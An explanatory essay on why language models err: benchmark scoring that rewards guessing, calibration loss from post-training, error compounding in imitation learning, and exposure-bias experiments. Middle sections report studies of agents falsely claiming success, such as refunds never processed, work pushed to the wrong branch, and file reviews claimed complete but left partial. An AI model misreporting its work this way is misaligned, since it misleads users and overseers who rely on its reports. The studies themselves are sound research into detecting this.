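Even a calibrated language model makes mistakes, because some facts follow no pattern it could have learned. A person's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from other birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. This applies even if every fact in the training data is true.

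A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often guesses instead because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

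Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each answers 60 correctly with high confidence and has a 25% chance of guessing the answer to any of the other 40. The model that answers "I don't know" to those 40 scores 60, while the one that guesses scores about 70 and ranks higher, despite giving about 30 wrong answers. Developers who train and select models for their test scores will therefore favour the one that guesses.

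Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and then deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for an answer is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. The model that guesses would then score 70 − 90 = −20, and the one that admits ignorance would still score 60. With t = 0.9, the penalty would be 9 points. Their survey of ten widely used benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

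The arithmetic is sound, and the survey shows that the incentive is common, but neither measures how much of any particular model's overconfidence comes from it. The incentive also exists without a distribution shift, since guessing raises the score even on a test of only familiar questions. The test and ordinary use differ in the consequences of a wrong answer. One could call this a concept shift, because the best response to the same question changes from a guess to "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues don't describe it that way, and they list distribution shift separately, as one of several causes of error.

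Post-training, the final stages of training, can also weaken calibration directly. In these stages developers turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions, often by reinforcement learning. In the GPT-4 plot, the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so after it. The questions were multiple-choice in both cases, so the difference comes from the model's training rather than its inputs.

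Developers often reward answers that human raters prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training can reward a plausible invention more than an admission of ignorance. This would explain the GPT-4 result, but one before-and-after comparison of a 2023 model can't show that raters' preferences caused it, or that current methods have the same effect. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training also reduces some errors, such as repeating common misconceptions. A model can therefore become more accurate on some questions while its probabilities become less reliable.

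### Measurements on current models

RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam), a test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, uses scoring close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models and a panel of radiologists took the test, which had 200 cases. The models rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong one with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

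The maximum was 2,000 points, or 10 per case. Because the gain and the loss are equal, a high-confidence answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. A model that answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right scores 400. If it answered only the 100 cases it was surest of and got 90 right, it would score 800.

The radiologists scored 988.7, and the highest model score was 758, by Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model but scored lower. Open-weight models and models built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The research team said several models would have scored much better if they had guessed less.

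These results show that current models can be overconfident, but not that distribution shift is the cause, because the test didn't compare the same models on familiar and unfamiliar scans. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test as a "spectrum biased" set of complex cases, meaning that it did not represent the usual mix of patients. If the second version has a similar bias, a model that was well calibrated on everyday scans could look overconfident on it. Testing the same models on a random sample of a hospital's scans would help show whether this happened.

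Agents can be overconfident about their own work as well as about facts. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false success", in which an agent reports that it has completed a task but the records show otherwise. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that it has processed a $686 refund when the database contains none.

Advani analysed 9,876 attempts at simulated customer-service tasks by agents from eight model families. Of the 1,730 failed attempts, 616 (36%) ended with a false report of success. He identified these from the wording of the final message, and human reviewers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model wrote out its reasoning before acting, but in the failed cases the reasoning tended to explain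 why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

In a second set of tasks, involving apps for music, shopping and payments, agents recorded "success" for 75.8% of 1,879 failed attempts. They recorded either "success" or "fail" in a database, so the result didn't depend on interpreting their language. But the figure doesn't estimate how often agents in general misreport their failures, because these agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani excluded attempts that recorded nothing and agent designs that always recorded success when they finished.

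Advani did not vary how familiar the tasks were, so this study also shows only that the overconfidence exists, but two of its comparisons give some indication of what affects it. On the app tasks, false reports made up 88% of failures at the easiest level and 70% at the hardest. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, one might expect that share to rise with difficulty, although hard tasks aren't necessarily unfamiliar. In the customer-service tests, false reports made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that outside checks reduce false reports, but only the telecom tasks allowed such checks, and Advani warns that other differences could explain the gap.

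False reports can also mislead other models that review an agent's work. Advani asked five language models to identify false successes among the customer-service attempts. Their best AUC was below 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5. Giving them the full task specification did not help. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete.

Some agents do real checks and then report more than those checks establish. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong branch, so the requested change was still unfinished. The tests gave the agent good grounds for confidence in the code, but they didn't check where it was uploaded. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of the misleading claims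 in this collection, though this figure doesn't show how often agents make misleading claims.

### Whether newer models are better calibrated

Training models to refuse more often and report uncertainty more accurately may be reducing these problems, but results from 2026 are mixed. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved the hallucination rate of Muse Spark 1.1, largely because the model refused more questions instead of answering them wrongly. Muse Spark 1.1 was also the best model in RadLE 2.0 at identifying cases to hand over to a human. However, Grok 4.5 hallucinated significantly more than its predecessor, even though it had more knowledge.

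Results for current coding agents are mixed too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five tasks that required reviewing a set of files. All the files fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line that was unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. The table shows what six of the models reported after those incomplete reviews, out of 100 runs each.

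| Model | Incomplete reviews | Disclosed the gap | Left it out | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Across all twelve models, 80.4% of incomplete reviews were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have covered everything or didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 41% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file. A language model sorted the reports into these categories, so some labels may be wrong, but the file counts came directly from records of what each agent had read.

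Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on RadLE 2.0, but it reported 39 of its 53 incomplete reviews as complete. A model that judges well when to give a diagnosis can therefore still misreport its work on a long task. The objection is right that developers can reduce confident errors, but the 2026 results don't show that they have done so consistently.

A model can refuse more questions without becoming better calibrated. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If it refused half of them at random, it would give about 20 wrong answers instead of 40, but it would also lose about 30 right ones, and about 60% of its remaining answers would be right, as before. To improve calibration, the model has to refuse mainly the questions it would have got wrong.

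Smyth and colleagues did not test whether unfamiliar conditions made the agents' reports worse, and the refusal figures for Muse Spark and Grok don't separate familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. A model that refuses at the right times on one set of questions could refuse at the wrong times on another. Developers can adjust its behaviour on the questions they have, but the adjustment may not work as well on other questions, just as temperature scaling worked on familiar photographs but became less reliable as the photographs changed.

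## How fast do errors compound when a system acts on its own outputs?

When a system's outputs affect its later inputs, as in driving a car or writing a paragraph, the harm from a first error depends largely on whether the system can undo it. If it can't, the expected number of bad steps can grow with the square of the task's length, and in some physical systems a small deviation grows exponentially.

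### A driver with no examples of the verge

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University developed ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle from camera images. It used imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. Each training example paired a camera image with the direction a person was steering. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the examples didn't show how to steer back from the edge. When the network drove, a slight error could take it off centre, where the images looked less like the training images. Its next steering decision was then less reliable and could take it closer to the edge.

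More recordings of good driving do little to fill this gap. The Register (2018) describes a driving model from Waymo, a self-driving car company, that was trained on the equivalent of 30 million examples. The model learned to respond properly to stop signs and traffic lights, but it often got stuck behind parked cars or crashed into them. It also behaved poorly when engineers disturbed its path or put it close to a collision.

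These failures could have more ordinary causes, such as a network that is too small or one that overfits a small data set. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, Ross and Bagnell ruled out both. Even a simple linear policy, or rule for choosing an action in each situation, could work well, and the error on held-out data was close to the training error. The held-out data also came from the expert's driving, so they contained no more examples of the verge than the training data did.

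### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner's extra loss from imitating an expert can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). Let εₜ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in the situations the expert reaches at step t, and let ε be the average of εₜ over all T steps.

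Until its first error, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a situation that the expert could have reached. The probability that its first error comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ. After that, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went, and the training data guarantee nothing. In the worst case, that step and all later ones cost 1 each, which makes T − t + 1 bad steps. So

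extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = εT²

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from how long the damage can last.

A lecture from Harvard University gives an example in which the lost reward grows this fast. The right first action leads to a state where the learner earns a reward at every step, and the wrong one leads to a state with no reward. The learner takes the wrong first action with probability εT but copies the expert perfectly on the rest of the expert's route, so its average error rate on that route is ε. The expert never visits the unrewarded state, so the learner has no examples of how to leave it and stays there until the end. If T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner has a 10% chance of losing the reward from nearly the whole run, or about 10 steps' worth on average.

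With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 bad steps, which is no use because there are only 100 steps. A more exact calculation assumes that each step has a 1% chance of an error and that the first error is never undone. Step t is then bad unless the first t steps were all free of error, so the expected number of bad steps is

Σₜ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] = T − (1 − ε)[1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ]/ε ≈ 37

This is an average over very different runs. About 37% of runs have no errors, and the other 63% average about 59 bad steps. If the system undid every error immediately, the expected number of bad steps would be εT, or 1. The table gives the same calculation for other run lengths, still with ε = 0.01.

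| Steps | Every error undone at once | First error never undone | Bound εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

If a system never recovers from its first error, doubling a task from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. On much longer tasks, almost every run fails early, so the number of bad steps can grow only about in proportion to the task's length.

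Errors can also cancel each other by chance. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example from Kääriäinen (2006) in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹]/(4ε) + 1/2

A model that continues the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 by looking only at the last digit would behave this way. After one slip, every digit is wrong until a second slip puts the sequence back in step. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, which is fewer than 37 but still far more than 1.

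Ross and Bagnell's bound allows for the worst case, but in many tasks an expert could soon correct an error. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uεT. If u is 5 steps, for example, the extra cost for ε = 0.01 and T = 100 is at most 5 steps. But here ε is the learner's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself, including any near the verge. A test on recordings of good driving doesn't measure that rate, which may be much higher. DAgger, a training method introduced in the same paper, lowers it by asking the expert what to do in those situations.

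### How long a run lasts without an error

For tasks in which a single error means failure, the useful quantity is how far a system gets before its first one. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before. It completes H steps without an error with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

At a required success rate of s = 0.5, a system with a per-step success probability of p = 0.99 completes 69 steps, and one with p = 0.999 completes 693. The two systems would differ by less than one percentage point on a test of single steps. Raising s to 0.9 reduces these lengths to about 10 and 105 steps.

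The formula is a baseline for the error rates that researchers measure in language models over long tasks. If a model completes fewer steps than its early accuracy predicts, its error rate must be rising during the task. If it completes more, the later steps may be easier, or the model may be correcting some of its errors.

### LeCun's argument against autoregressive models

In 2023 Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, used similar arithmetic to argue that autoregressive language models have a basic flaw. If each token has probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

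P(right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With a per-token error rate of e = 0.001, the probability that an answer is correct is 37% at 1,000 tokens and less than 0.005% at 10,000. Training can reduce e but not to zero, so a long enough answer is almost certain to be wrong. LeCun concluded that developers could not make these models factual, according to *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on his keynote that July.

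One assumption is that errors at different tokens are independent. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. But an exponential decline doesn't strictly require independence. By the chain rule, the probability that n tokens contain no error is always

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

where eₜ is the probability of an error at token t if there has been none before it. This product falls at least exponentially if every eₜ stays above some fixed positive number. It also makes no difference to the product if one error makes others more likely, since an answer with one error already counts as wrong.

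The chance of an error at token t, eₜ, may be close to zero for most tokens. Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens, but only 20 of them determine the next step and the rest write it out. If the model has a 1% chance of error at each of those 20 and never errs elsewhere, it gets the whole proof right 82% of the time. If it had a 1% chance of error at all 1,000 tokens, it would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. Reliability therefore depends more on the number of difficult decisions than on the number of tokens, although longer proofs usually need more decisions. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that generating token by token reduces reliability, at a rate that depends on how the tokens in the output are correlated.

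LeCun's formula also assumes that the model never corrects itself. A reply in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, notice the problem and revise it. The probability of a wrong answer can therefore go down as the text gets longer. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.001 at each token and, once off track, returns with probability 0.01 at each token. In the long run it is off track for a share of

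0.001/(0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9%

of the time. After 10,000 tokens it would be on track with a probability of about 91%, instead of less than 0.005%.

A more careful definition of e could save the formula. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes slides that define e as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. If an answer that contains a mistake and then a correction counts as correct, the mistake never took it outside that set. Recovery is then impossible by definition, but e covers only the errors that the model will never correct, so counting the model's visible mistakes is not enough to estimate it.

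Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra in LeCun's argument but treats it as an empirical question whether the formula fits systems that use a verifier, which checks the model's output as it works. If a formula that allows for recoverable errors fits the data better, LeCun's argument is wrong about those systems.

LeCun's conclusion doesn't hold for every autoregressive model, because a model that writes one token at a time can still correct what it wrote earlier. The formula better describes irreversible actions, such as sending a payment. It may also fit confident failures better than other errors, because nothing prompts a correction when an agent reports success without checking its work, as many agents did in the customer-service tests described above.

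### When plain imitation is enough

The quadratic bound treats ε as fixed, but ε depends on how much data the learner has seen, and longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) accounted for this and found that plain imitation can sometimes keep error from growing with the length of the task. This requires the learner to minimise log loss (−log p), which language models usually train on.

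A simple case shows why. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and the learner chooses from a list of N policies that includes the expert's own. It picks one that matches every action in n complete demonstrations. If a policy has probability δ of departing from the expert at any point in a run, it matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. A policy with a large δ is unlikely to pass this test. Adding up the chances over all N policies shows that, with probability at least 1 − η, the one the learner picks has

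δ ≤ ln(N/η)/n

The number of steps T doesn't appear in this expression. With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and η = 0.01, the learner has at most a 1.8% chance of departing from the expert during a run, whether the run has 100 steps or 10,000. If a failed run has a total loss of 1, the expected extra loss is at most 0.018 at any length. If every bad step has a loss of 1, the expected extra loss is at most 0.018T, which grows in proportion to T rather than T².

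This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's εT² bound, because ε falls as the demonstrations get longer. In the Harvard example, the learner took the wrong first action with probability εT. After n demonstrations of the right first action, a sensible learner would take the wrong one with probability about 1/n. That makes ε about 1/(nT), so the bound becomes about T/n.

The result requires the learner's list to contain the expert's policy and the same policy to apply at every step. If the learner had to choose a separate rule for each step, there would be Nᵀ combinations and the logarithm would grow with T. The total cost of a run must also have a limit that doesn't grow with T, or some growth will remain, as it does when every bad step costs 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that the analysis also requires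 the learner to be able to choose exactly the same action as the expert.

Even when all these conditions hold, the learner still hasn't learned how to return from the verge. It is only guaranteed to get there rarely. Language models trained on human text may not fully meet the conditions, because there may be no setting of a model's parameters that exactly reproduces how people write.

### When small deviations grow exponentially

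A learner can exactly match the expert when it chooses from a finite list, such as the moves in a chess game or the tokens in a language model's vocabulary. A steering angle can take any value, so a learner might come very close to the expert's angle every time without ever matching it. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a smoothly varying function that a learner can estimate from n examples with an error of about 1/n. The probability that the estimate is exactly right is still zero, so ε in the quadratic bound would be 1. Rounding the angles to a fixed set of values makes exact agreement possible, but the rounding error can compound too.

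Simchowitz and colleagues then asked how bad the compounding could get in systems that seem forgiving. In the systems they chose, the effect of a small push fades exponentially, both when nobody steers and when the expert does. The expert's policy is smooth and has no randomness. The learner sees only the expert's demonstrations, and doesn't know in advance how the system responds to its actions. They prove that such systems exist in which a learner can reach a small error εₙ on the expert's data, but its extra cost in use is at least proportional to

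min(1.05ᵀ · εₙ, a fixed ceiling)

1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The result applies to any training method that learns only from the demonstrations, provided the policy it produces is smooth, has no memory, and adds either no random noise or the same noise in every situation.

A simplified version with one number shows how this happens. Let x be the distance from the expert's path, and suppose it changes at each step according to

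next x = ±1.05x + u

where u is the learner's correction. The sign is fixed, but the learner doesn't know which it is. If it chooses u = −1.05x and the sign is plus, the deviation disappears in one step. If the sign is minus, the same correction multiplies the deviation by −2.1, and an initial error of 0.001 grows to about 1.7 in ten steps. Choosing u = 1.05x has the opposite problem, and making no correction lets the deviation grow by 5% per step either way. No fixed multiple of x works for both signs. The expert's data can't reveal the sign, because the expert never leaves the path and x is always zero.

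This is the verge problem again, except that the learner also may not know which way to steer. The simplified system is harsher than those in the theorem because it drifts away if nobody steers. In the theorem's systems, doing nothing would be safe, but a learner that did nothing would not be copying the expert. In simulations of one such system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that random actions did better than all the learned policies they tested. They also found that performance in use worsened during training while error on held-out expert data fell, so a developer relying on held-out data would have thought the policy was improving.

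Policies that break the theorem's assumptions can do better. In one method, action chunking, the learner commits to several actions at a time without observing their results in between. Errors in simulations with chunking did not grow exponentially, which Simchowitz and colleagues attribute to the system's tendency to settle when left alone. But they prove that if the system is unstable without the expert's control, the error can grow as fast as 2ᵀ, again up to a ceiling, and that no policy learned from demonstrations alone can avoid this in every such system.

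Better data can also help. If the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, and the expert's actions bring the system back from small disturbances, a smooth policy's extra cost is guaranteed to grow at most in proportion to T. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies and cites the exponential result as the reason changing the learning procedure alone isn't enough.

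These worst-case results prove that errors grow exponentially in some systems that look forgiving, but not that they do so in most robots. Which theory applies depends first on whether the learner can match the expert exactly. If it can, and Foster's other conditions hold, enough demonstrations make any departure from the expert rare. If it can only come close, the outcome depends on whether its own corrections shrink or enlarge small deviations, and demonstrations that never leave the expert's path may not contain the information it needs to distinguish the two kinds of correction.

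Language models output tokens from a finite list, so the exponential result doesn't apply to them directly. A robot whose model outputs movements as tokens still has the rounding problem, because the tokens stand for continuous movements.

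## What did experiments on text generation find about exposure bias?

Language models predict worse when they continue their own text instead of human text, but results differ on how much worse and on whether the gap widens as the text gets longer. They differ partly because the experiments used different text lengths, methods of choosing each word and measures of error. A translation experiment suggests that exposure bias does more harm when the input is also unlike the training data.

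### The original claim

The two 2015 papers that made exposure bias well known said that errors would build up quickly. Their main evidence was that the new training methods they proposed raised scores on tasks such as image captioning and translation. Neither paper measured whether errors became more common towards the end of an output.

Better scores can have causes other than reduced exposure bias. Ranzato and colleagues trained their model on its own outputs, but also rewarded it for the score they later used to test it. For news headlines, they tried two such scores, ROUGE-2 and BLEU, which both measure how many short word sequences an output shares with a human-written one. Rewarding ROUGE-2 raised that score from 13.0 to 16.2, but the model's BLEU score was 5.8, below the 8.2 of ordinary teacher forcing. Training on its own outputs therefore didn't make the model better in general.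 Bengio and colleagues reported a gain on sentence parsing, but said it was unclear whether it came from fixing the mismatch between training and generation or from less overfitting.

Their speech experiment came closest to a direct comparison. A network labelled short slices of recorded speech from the sound and the previous slice's label. It got 15.0% of labels wrong when given the true previous label and 46.0% wrong when it used its own prediction instead. The two figures come from different recordings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

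However, the task was unusual because the same label often applies to several slices in a row, so the previous label is a strong clue to the next one. Bengio and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to rely on the labels and neglect the sound. A network that had only ever received its own labels got about 35% wrong in both tests. Exposure bias can clearly be severe when neighbouring outputs are nearly identical, but neighbouring words in a sentence differ much more.

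### Why a perfect model would have no exposure bias

Teacher forcing never shows a model its own text, but it does push that text towards human text. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, show this by rewriting the training loss. Let P be the distribution of human text and Q the distribution of text that the model writes when it draws each word from its own probabilities. The average loss on a text W is

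E[−log Q(W)] = D(P‖Q) + a constant

where the average is over human texts and D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A model that brought the loss to its minimum would write exactly like its human sources and so have no exposure bias.

Schmidt, who regards exposure bias as a failure to generalise, adds that researchers judge it by a measure other than likelihood and usually don't say what that measure is. This matters because a model can often write bad text and still score well on likelihood. Suppose a model writes perfect human text nine times in ten and gibberish the tenth time. Its loss on a human text is only −log 0.9, or about 0.105, higher than a perfect model's. Over a text of 100 words, that is about 0.001 per word, which a developer would hardly notice.

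The objection proves that exposure bias isn't inevitable, but not that it is small, because real models fall short of the minimum. It also assumes that the system samples its words. Many systems instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word. Under greedy decoding, a perfect model of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time would write only heads, and sequences like that would be rare in the training data.

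### Errors that come from the language

Machine translations written from left to right tend to be less accurate towards the end of the sentence. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed accumulated errors. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2018) tested this explanation by training a second set of models to write from right to left. If accumulated errors were the main cause, these models should have done worse on the left half of the sentence, which they wrote last.

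Right-to-left models translated the left half of the sentence better, even though they generate it last. From German to English, the right-to-left model scored 9.41 BLEU on the left half and 7.83 on the right. Translations from English into German and Chinese followed the same pattern, but in Japanese the right half was more accurate whichever direction the model wrote in. Wu and colleagues attribute this to grammar. English tends to put the main subject first and the details after it, which makes the beginning more predictable, and Japanese tends to do the reverse.

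They then gave the models the true preceding words during translation, so that no earlier error could affect the next word. The table shows how many BLEU points each half gained.

| Translation | Direction of writing | Gain in the half written first | Gain in the half written last |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | left to right | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| German to English | right to left | 0.62 | 1.00 |
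| English to German | left to right | 1.53 | 1.76 |
| English to German | right to left | 1.92 | 3.60 |
| English to Chinese | left to right | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| English to Chinese | right to left | 1.77 | 2.82 |
| English to Japanese | left to right | 2.01 | 2.82 |
| English to Japanese | right to left | 1.35 | 1.50 |

When the true words were supplied, the half written last gained more in all eight cases, so errors were carrying over from one word to the next. But the left half of the German translations still scored higher than the right, 9.43 to 8.36 for the left-to-right model, so most of that model's original 1.3-point gap had some other cause.

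The gains in the table probably overstate the harm from errors. A sentence usually has several correct translations, and the true preceding words show the model which one its output will be scored against. If a model writes "physician" where the reference has "doctor", it loses points without having made a mistake.

### A small effect that doesn't grow

Tianxing He and colleagues tested the claim on open-ended text by changing only whether the model continued real text or its own. They trained a 16-layer transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. They gave it the first 20 words of an article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 words that came either from the real article or from the model itself. The model then wrote 20 more words. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have written much better after real prefixes than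 after its own, and the gap should have grown as the prefixes got longer.

Their first measure, EB-M, is a ratio:

EB-M = (score after real prefixes) / (score after the model's own prefixes)

A ratio of 1 means the source of the prefix makes no difference. With BLEU as the score, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 at every length, and with four other automatic scores it never exceeded 1.01. To check that the test could detect a bad prefix, the researchers shuffled the words in the real prefixes. The ratio then rose to 1.06 for prefixes of 20 words and 1.10 for prefixes of 60.

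Unlike EB-M, a second measure called EB-C checks whether a continuation fits its own prefix. It compares the model's probabilities for the next word with the correct ones. Nobody knows the correct probabilities for human text, so He and colleagues used a large model as the source of "real" text and trained a smaller one on its samples. The small model's predictions were between 0% and 3% further from the correct ones after its own prefixes than after real ones, and this gap again did not grow. Shuffling the prefix made the predictions almost 90% worse by one of the two distance measures they used.

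The most surprising result was that the longer the model wrote after a shuffled prefix, the less damage remained in its output. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021) calls this self-recovery and suggests that it counteracts exposure bias. Human raters also gave similar quality scores to continuations of 60-word prefixes, averaging 3.61 on a scale of 0 to 5 when the prefix was real and 3.59 when the model had written it.

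But the raters judged whether the text was grammatical, informative and logical, not whether it was true. One printed sample is about "Angel of Death", a song from a 1986 album by the band Slayer. The model's own prefix placed the song on an invented album from 2004, and its continuation said the single came out in June 2005. The continuation is fluent and fits the prefix, but it is false partly because the prefix was. The experiment shows that the model could return to normal-looking text after a bad prefix, but it gives little evidence about whether the model could return to accurate text.

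A ratio near 1 also doesn't mean the text is good. As He and colleagues point out, a model that ignored the preceding words would have no exposure bias by their measures, but it would write nonsense.

### An effect that grows with length

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found a larger effect that did grow. They treated text generation as a form of imitation learning, in which the prefix is the situation, the next word is the action and the language model is the learner. The error at each step is the KL divergence between the expert's probabilities o and the model's probabilities p:

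error = Σ o(w|prefix) · log [o(w|prefix) / p(w|prefix)]

where the sum runs over every possible next word w. Let ε be the average error per step on human prefixes, and R the total error over l steps on the model's own prefixes. If the model did equally well on both, R would equal lε. The excess accumulated error is the percentage by which R exceeds this:

excess = 100 · (R − lε) / (lε)

For example, if a model has an average error of 0.1 per step on human prefixes, its expected total error over 500 steps is 50. If its total error on prefixes it generated is 80, the excess is 60%.

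The experiment used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The ideal expert would be the true distribution of human text, which the researchers approximated with a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia. They gave the original model 20,000 50-token prompts and let it write up to a length of 512 tokens. The results depended heavily on the decoding method, the rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities.

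| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy (most likely token) | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search (keeps the five best candidates) | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from flattened probabilities | 25% | 0.16 |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling from the tokens that cover 94% of the probability | 49% | 0.22 |
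| Human text | – | 0.03 |

The decoding methods with the most excess error also produced the most repetitive text. Under greedy decoding, the model wrote the same sentence about a blockade over and over. Arora and colleagues take this link as evidence that accumulated error lowers quality. But repetition might also raise the error, because repetitive text is an unusual prefix.

The paper describes the growth of total error as near-quadratic, which seems too strong. The percentage by which exposure bias raised total error grew roughly linearly with text length, reaching about 70% at 512 tokens in the worst case tested. At that rate, doubling the text from 256 to 512 tokens multiplies total error by about 2.5, compared with 2 if there were no exposure bias and 4 if growth were quadratic. Total error at 512 tokens was about 1.7 times what it would have been without exposure bias, while the worst-case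 bound from imitation learning would allow 512 times.

Developers usually evaluate language models by perplexity, which doesn't include this excess. Perplexity is

exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(true word | true prefix)]

or roughly the number of words between which the model is undecided at each step. Since it uses only true prefixes, its logarithm equals ε plus a constant. In the experiment, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per step on human prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per step on the model's own. These correlations compare different text lengths for one model, so they don't show how badly perplexity would rank different models.

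The weakest part of the experiment is the expert, because when GPT-2 repeats a sentence ten times, the text is unlike the expert's training data too, and the expert's probabilities may also be wrong. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports this problem in newer models. When a large teacher model evaluated text by a smaller student, the teacher's predictions drifted further from the ones it made on its own text as the student's text got longer.

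### Why the two studies disagree

The decoding method explains some of the difference between the two studies. He and colleagues sampled from the model's probabilities, while the highest excess errors in the later study came from greedy decoding and beam search. But plain sampling still gave an excess error of 39% in the later study.

The length of the generated text explains more. If that 39% built up linearly over about 460 tokens, the average excess would be about 5% over the first 60 tokens and about 10% at the sixtieth token. He et al. stopped at 60 words in their main tests, with some checks at 80 and 100, and found 0% to 3%. Length could therefore account for most of the gap between 39% and 3%, but not all of it.

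The two studies also measured error differently. Suppose only one next word is possible, and a bad prefix lowers the model's probability for it from 1% to 0.01%. The KL divergence doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2. Total variation distance, one of the two distances used in EB-C, rises only from 0.99 to 0.9999, because it cannot exceed 1. A bad prediction that becomes much worse therefore adds a lot to the error measured in the 2022 study, but very little to the error measured in the earlier one.

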